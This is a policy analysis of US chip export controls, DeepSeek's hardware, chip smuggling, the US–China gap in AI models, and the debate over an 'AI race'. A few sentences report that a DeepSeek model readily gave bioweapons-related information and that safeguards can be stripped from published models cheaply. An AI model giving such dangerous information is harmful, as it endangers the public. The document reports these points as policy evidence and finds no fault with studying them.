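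Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese companies this way. Kok and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that Nvidia had stopped shipping them despite holding some US licences. They also cited a Reuters report that Beijing was urging companies to buy Chinese chips and had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. China's government therefore chose to accept some of the shortage. This is also a problem for Huang's argument, because Beijing was protecting Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia even when Washington was willing to allow sales.

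Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, such as in Malaysia, without bringing the chips into China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to restrict this, which took effect three days later. The department's export-control office, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

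*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the rule's terms. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, in one data center or several working as a single unit. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It formally removes most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that the Trump administration had refused to enforce.

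An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been almost three times the threshold. On 760 chips, V3's pretraining would have taken nearly five months instead of less than two. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to serve customers or run experiments, but training a leading model abroad without a licence has become much harder.

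### The chips behind DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek released its next major models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, in April 2026. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* traced both to Blackwell chips, the generation that followed Hopper. Selling these chips to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one.

The evidence comes from the published weights. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. An H800 has 132, while the Blackwell types have 148 or 152. Traces of the starting numbers survive training, so a researcher can test which type of chip reproduces them. The method correctly identified the chip type for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. With about 6 trillion combinations tested,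 the best match expected by chance was about 8 standard deviations above the noise. The strongest matches for six recent Chinese models, including both V4s, were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it.

That is very good evidence about the chip that created the starting numbers and weaker evidence about the chips that did the months of training, though a company would have little reason to start a model on one type and train it on another. It doesn't show where the chips were. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, and Unemployment Labs did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies still matched Hopper chips.

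Training V4-Pro would have taken an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips running for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. Amodei had written that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. If a few thousand are enough to train each new near-frontier model, the controls can't prevent such models, however well they limit China's total supply. They can still limit how many experiments developers can run before the final training run and how many people can use the model.

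DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly to the Blackwell finding.

### Could anyone hide $10 billion of chips?

Amodei thought smuggling had a natural limit. He wrote that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026), estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

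If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, then 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 to 1 million chips. Even at $30,000 each, they would have cost more than $20 billion. The chip count and cost are rough estimates, but both are close to or above the amounts Amodei thought would be hard to smuggle.

The full estimate depends on SemiAnalysis's private data, but its public evidence comes from customs statistics. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them, so a server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia counts among China's imports from Taiwan but not among Taiwan's exports to China. China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers sent to China. The category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so Nanos and colleagues looked at prices and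 found that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. They put the value visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more for 2026, and they believe even more chips reach China by re-export from the US.

They call the trade figures "infallible", which is too strong, because customs records don't identify the chip inside a server and an average price can hide a mix of servers. But the prices are hard to explain without a large number of AI servers. Amodei was partly right, since the trade was too big to stay invisible, but the chips still arrived. The industry's growth may also have made them easier to miss, since $10 billion was more than a quarter of Nvidia's quarterly revenue just before the DeepSeek selloff and less than a tenth by late 2026.

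Nvidia's responses changed. In January 2025 it called DeepSeek's work "fully export control compliant". In December 2025, after press reports that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, it said the method described seemed farfetched but that it pursued any tip. By November 2026 it was investigating its own compliance. Huang resigned that month over a personal scandal and returned 11 days later with Trump's support. According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that the company should continue its "thorough internal investigation". Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export compliance. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

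Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said Nvidia still had to answer for "unaccounted-for chips", according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). He and other lawmakers were pressing for the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop foreign buyers from diverting legally exported chips to China.

### China's shortage and its own chips

Chinese companies say they are short of chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November 2026 that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that his company might scale back its long-term data center plans. Executives don't usually volunteer bad news to shareholders, so these statements are stronger evidence than complaints to a government would be.

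Kok and colleagues also give estimates of the scale. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimated that overseas data centers supplied about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this overseas capacity would equal about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Together, the 30 percent and 1 million figures imply a total of about 3.3 million H100 equivalents for all Chinese companies. The figures come from different organizations and may not measure the same thing, but they suggest that China as a whole already had the "millions of chips" on which Amodei's fork depends, although no single Chinese company had close to that many.

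Replacing Nvidia would be difficult. It supplied 55 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, according to Wang's figures. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98 percent of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

Chinese chips have nevertheless improved. Running a finished model on them is easier than training a new one, but Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported in June that Huawei's chips were now being used to refine a DeepSeek model after its main training. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole. One possible exception is LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained entirely on specialized AI chips. Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model's weights.

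DeepSeek is moving toward Huawei. Liang told investors that using more Chinese chips for training was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering them as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. On 30 September DeepSeek released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that each company can supply what the other needs, since DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei lacks a leading AI developer to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

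Huang warned of this, and it is happening because of a shortage that Amodei wanted. Both can be right if the controls deprive Chinese companies of computing power for several years but leave China with a stronger chip industry afterward. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) quoted experts who expected both effects from the latest restrictions. Whether that trade-off is good for the US depends on how much the next few years matter, and Amodei thinks they matter more than any that follow.

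### The gap in late 2026

Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind the leading American models. Several organizations have measured the gap since then. CAISI (2026), a US government center that tests AI models, compared V4-Pro with American models on nine benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The technology news site The Decoder reported an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, and 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026) reported scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

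| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| British institute, in The Decoder | Open models and the frontier | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and US models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
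| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Best Chinese and US models | After September 2026 | About 3 percent, down from 15 earlier in the year |
| Artificial Analysis, in 박 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the top US model | October 2026 | 3 points |

The gaps look smaller in percent and points than in months partly because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4-Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI's overall ratings were 800 for V4-Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time.

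On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and some of the questions weren't public. Its figure is the better guide to the gap in April 2026, though DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September and other Chinese companies have since moved ahead of V4-Pro. Cyberattack tests also showed a wide gap. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

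The gap has stayed at several months or narrowed a little, though one would expect it to have widened if American companies had pulled far ahead in chips and Chinese ones had been cut off. By the earlier formula, a delay of four to eight months corresponds to a disadvantage in computing power of about 1.6 to 2.5 times, much less than strict controls should have produced. Smuggled and rented chips are one likely reason, and distillation may be another, so the result counts against the controls as the US enforced them. It is much weaker evidence about the well-enforced controls that Amodei asked for, because the US didn't have them.

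In late 2026, the world is not clearly unipolar or bipolar. American companies have the strongest models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind with open-weight models. Amodei's two scenarios concerned AI more capable than almost any human at almost everything, and the period he gave includes 2027. The remote-access rule may be a better test of export controls than R1 was, since Chinese companies trained their 2026 models before the rule took effect.

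## The "Sputnik moment" remark and the dispute over an AI race

On Sunday 26 January 2025, the day before the selloff, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." The Soviet Union had beaten the United States into space with the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, wrote that R1 suggested China had caught up and might be about to overtake the US. The comparison implied that the two countries were in a contest and that America had to respond. Andreessen didn't propose a specific response in his post, but his firm soon did.

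### What Andreessen's firm wanted

Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups, called the Sputnik analogy "a bit imprecise" in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025) and thought it probably understated what had happened. Rockets are slow and expensive to build, while anyone can copy software instantly, and he expected AI to take on almost every kind of desk work. He also thought that whoever controls the models will influence what people learn about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

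Rampell wanted open models and light regulation. He wrote that officials had worried about China copying open American models, and now American companies wanted to copy an open Chinese one. He blamed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he said tried to constrain computing power and bar open source. The order did neither, but it required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and directed officials to study open weights. V3's training used about a thirtieth as many operations, so an American company could have trained and published the same model without having to report the run.

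He also wrote that overregulation had cut the number of startups founded in China each year from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024. If he is right, R1 came from the more heavily regulated country, which weakens the argument that America needs light regulation to keep up.

a16z had money at stake. It has invested in Hippocratic AI and Eve, Rampell's examples of companies that build products on other companies' models, and cheaper models cut their costs. The firm had also used the China argument before R1. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a16z paid for a 2024 website that warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.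 Transformer is also connected to the dispute, because its main funder finances research groups that helped shape the chip controls.

On a16z's podcast in February 2025, Sinofsky and Casado (2025) discussed how founders and policymakers should act if R1 really was a Sputnik moment, in an episode titled *DeepSeek*. Andreessen later discussed R1 and a "New AI Cold War" on the podcast Invest Like The Best. By April 2026 his co-founder Ben Horowitz was arguing that America's closed models had let China take the lead in open ones. The summary of his talk, a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), claims without giving evidence that DeepSeek is "inside every major US company and university lab".

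### How well the comparison fits

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except send radio beeps. It frightened Americans partly because the rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The US launched its own satellite within four months. In 1958 Congress created NASA and began spending heavily on science education, and in 1969 American astronauts landed on the Moon.

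The Soviet Union pulled ahead in 1957 by doing something nobody else had done, but R1, released in January 2025, did something OpenAI had done four months earlier. OpenAI had also already shown better results from its next model, so DeepSeek was ahead only in giving such a model away. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, wrote that R1 was no technical advance on existing models. He cited an audit in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims less often than the average for ten leading chatbots (30 percent of the time, compared with 40) but gave no answer more often (53 percent, compared with 22).

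The comparison works better as a description of the surprise, because both events shocked the public much more than specialists. The Soviet government had said in 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite, and DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost a month before the panic. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy, that his company had for more than a year regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable AI developer.

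The Sputnik comparison is weakest as a guide to what America should do. Sputnik led to a large government program, but Rampell used the comparison to argue that government should do less. America had also already begun a large spending effort. The White House had announced Stargate, a privately financed $500 billion plan for data centers, the week before Andreessen's post.

Zakaria argued in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment* that the episode was "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik". He wrote that few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company that had excelled at low cost in the most important technology of the future. The low cost was less remarkable than it seemed, but he was right that China is a broader economic rival than the Soviet Union was.

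Malik thought that the comparison revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek, and that the same model from an American university would have won praise without the turmoil. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the worry was irrational. Someone who fears what China's government might do with advanced AI has a reason to care where a model comes from.

DeepSeek also differed from the Soviet space program in its funding and its openness. Its money came from a hedge fund, though in April 2025 the House Select Committee on China alleged that its ties to Chinese government interests "are significant". Claims Journal (2025) reported that the committee cited corporate filings connecting DeepSeek to state-linked hardware distributors and a Chinese research institute. Such ties are evidence of access and influence, but they don't show that the state ordered or paid for R1.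 The Soviet Union kept even the name of its chief rocket designer secret, while DeepSeek published its methods and weights, so Americans could use R1 the day it came out.

### Was China racing?

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, published *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* in MIT Technology Review (2025) six days before the selloff. They objected to treating AI as a contest that one side must lose, and to the assumption that a war over Taiwan was inevitable. They also wrote that the gap between leading American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared". That claim was too strong, since most later estimates put the gap at several months.

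Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, called the idea that the US and China are racing to dominate the world largely "a fiction", because there is no race unless both sides are trying to win. He made this argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close, and that the government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI to grow the economy. In their view, the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation.

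Chinese policy documents support them. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" toward it. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one national project. The heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do say they want to build AGI, but Transformer noted that they had far less money. Zhipu, for example, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison soon became outdated, as Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, in a round backed by Tencent.

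Hawks reply that Beijing's actions matter more than its plans. In written testimony to the Select Committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that people should increasingly see Chinese companies' successes as part of a state-backed campaign to steal American AI. Amodei told ChinaTalk that two hostile powers will race to build AI "by default" because it has so much economic and military value.

The skeptics have the better evidence so far about Beijing's aims. As late as October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei could still be right, since a government can change its mind. China can also compete hard without aiming for AGI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes a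 race to a finish line from a "platform race", in which countries compete to have the world build on their technology, and places China increasingly in the latter.

### Is a close race worth running?

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that if China is racing and has drawn level, the United States has reason to cooperate, not to race harder as many Americans concluded. They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has ten miles to go, might sensibly run. But if both start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

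Their reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Let winning be worth W, losing cost L, and a truce be worth zero. For a country with probability p of winning, racing beats a truce only if

pW > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (W + L)

If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, racing makes sense only if a country has a better than 75 percent chance of winning. At even odds, the prize must be larger than the loss.

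The argument depends on the truce being possible. If one country stops and the other doesn't, the one that stopped loses for certain, so racing at even odds is better than stopping alone. Goldstein and Salib therefore proposed a laboratory run jointly by both countries, with inspections modeled on nuclear arms treaties. Amodei didn't think such an agreement was realistic, because no authority above the two governments could enforce it. Chip controls would instead raise America's chance of winning, which is a consistent answer to the argument if they produce a large enough lead.

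### Does talk of a race create one?

Triolo argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that race talk had become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". American officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the other, so they restricted China's chips. China responded by building its own chip industry, which looked to Americans like proof of a race. Triolo's greatest worry was Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips are made. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to reach AGI with those chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reported that contributors to a Cambridge essay collection also warned that the race framing could become self-fulfilling.

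This is hard to reconcile with the claim that China isn't racing, because if the prophecy has already fulfilled itself, the race is real. The two claims are compatible only if the danger still lies ahead, as Ó hÉigeartaigh says it does. There is good evidence that export controls sped up China's effort to make chips, but little sign that they have persuaded its government to pursue AGI. Beijing had also announced in 2017, five years before the first chip rule, that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Hawks such as Amodei conclude that the incentives to compete would exist whatever Americans said, but nobody can test this.

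### The race and AI safety

Race skeptics also say fear of losing makes people careless. Rendall and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" in which countries weaken safety rules to move faster. Besides defeat and war, they fear that people could lose control of AI systems more intelligent than humans. Triolo adds that export controls and blacklists have blocked cooperation on safety with China. He notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

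Amodei told ChinaTalk that he still worried about racing and that this was one reason to support chip controls. When two countries are level, he argued, neither can risk slowing down. If the US were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. A country can gain such a lead by moving faster, but slowing its rival leaves it more time for care.

Most estimates in 2026 put the actual US lead at four to eight months, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. The plan also needs American companies to slow down together. Amodei said a law could require that, but he also called the argument that regulation would let China jump ahead "absolutely correct". Talk of a race makes such a law harder to pass. Industry groups had already used the argument about China against SB 1047, which the governor of California vetoed in 2024.

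The two sides also disagree about whether China would cooperate. Amodei understood that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China and found little interest. He also said DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other model his company had tested for bioweapons risk, because nothing stopped it from giving dangerous information. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw "a strong appetite for cooperation", citing a national AI safety association launched in February 2025 and a Chinese proposal for global AI governance that July. In spring 2026 Transformer cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. Public proposals commit China to little, so they are weak evidence of what it would accept, but Amodei was relaying an impression of talks he hadn't attended.

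### Believing in the race while opposing the controls

People's views on the race don't determine their views on chip controls. Amodei accepts the idea of a race and wants strict controls, while Triolo rejects both. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, accepted that there was a race but thought Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to build its own. He said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Nvidia also argued that America wins by selling its technology widely.

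This dispute stems from a disagreement about whether the race has a finish line. If AGI is close and the first country to build it gains lasting power, keeping chips from China for a few years could decide the outcome. If AI instead spreads gradually, like electricity, selling more chips wins more of the market. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also doubted that there was a clear end point. The writer expected that even if an American company reached superintelligence, Chinese companies would follow closely, much as other countries did with the atomic bomb.

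### How Washington used the episode

Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". He had revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the selloff, so the panic didn't cause that decision. Sacks nevertheless cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order. In a bipartisan report in April, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a serious national security threat that sent Americans' data to China (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). The committee recommended strengthening export controls and preparing in case they failed, CyberScoop reported.

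The administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticized the plan for treating AI as a contest "with a single finish line and a single victor". The plan called for less regulation, faster construction of data centers and more American open models, much as a16z had wanted. The firm and its allies had already sought most of this before R1, and DeepSeek gave them a better argument for it.

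In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). Their report of 20 November, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), found that these models were already in wide use because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen that help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The article also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

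The chairs compared this to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to Chinese developers, and Airbnb ran its models on servers in the US, which the committees agreed greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A developer also can't switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. The chairs were more convincing when they warned that companies may come to depend on future versions and that ordinary tests may miss unsafe behavior in a model.

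They also warned about hackers, citing public reports that someone who broke into South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They wrote that anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model for a few thousand dollars. The same would be true of an American model, yet their 12 recommendations included a national effort to build open-weight models, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They also wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) had called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

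### How Beijing treated DeepSeek

Chinese leaders embraced DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited him and other entrepreneurs to a televised symposium. The government also pushed businesses harder to adopt AI and made open models part of national policy. The House report quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the report, state investment funds and subsidized computing power help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

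Beijing appears to have seen how well R1 had done abroad and decided to build on it. DeepSeek had started without outside investors, and neither its early history nor the House report's evidence shows that Beijing planned R1 as an export. The policy may change as the models improve. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American companies could keep using the versions they had downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for better ones.
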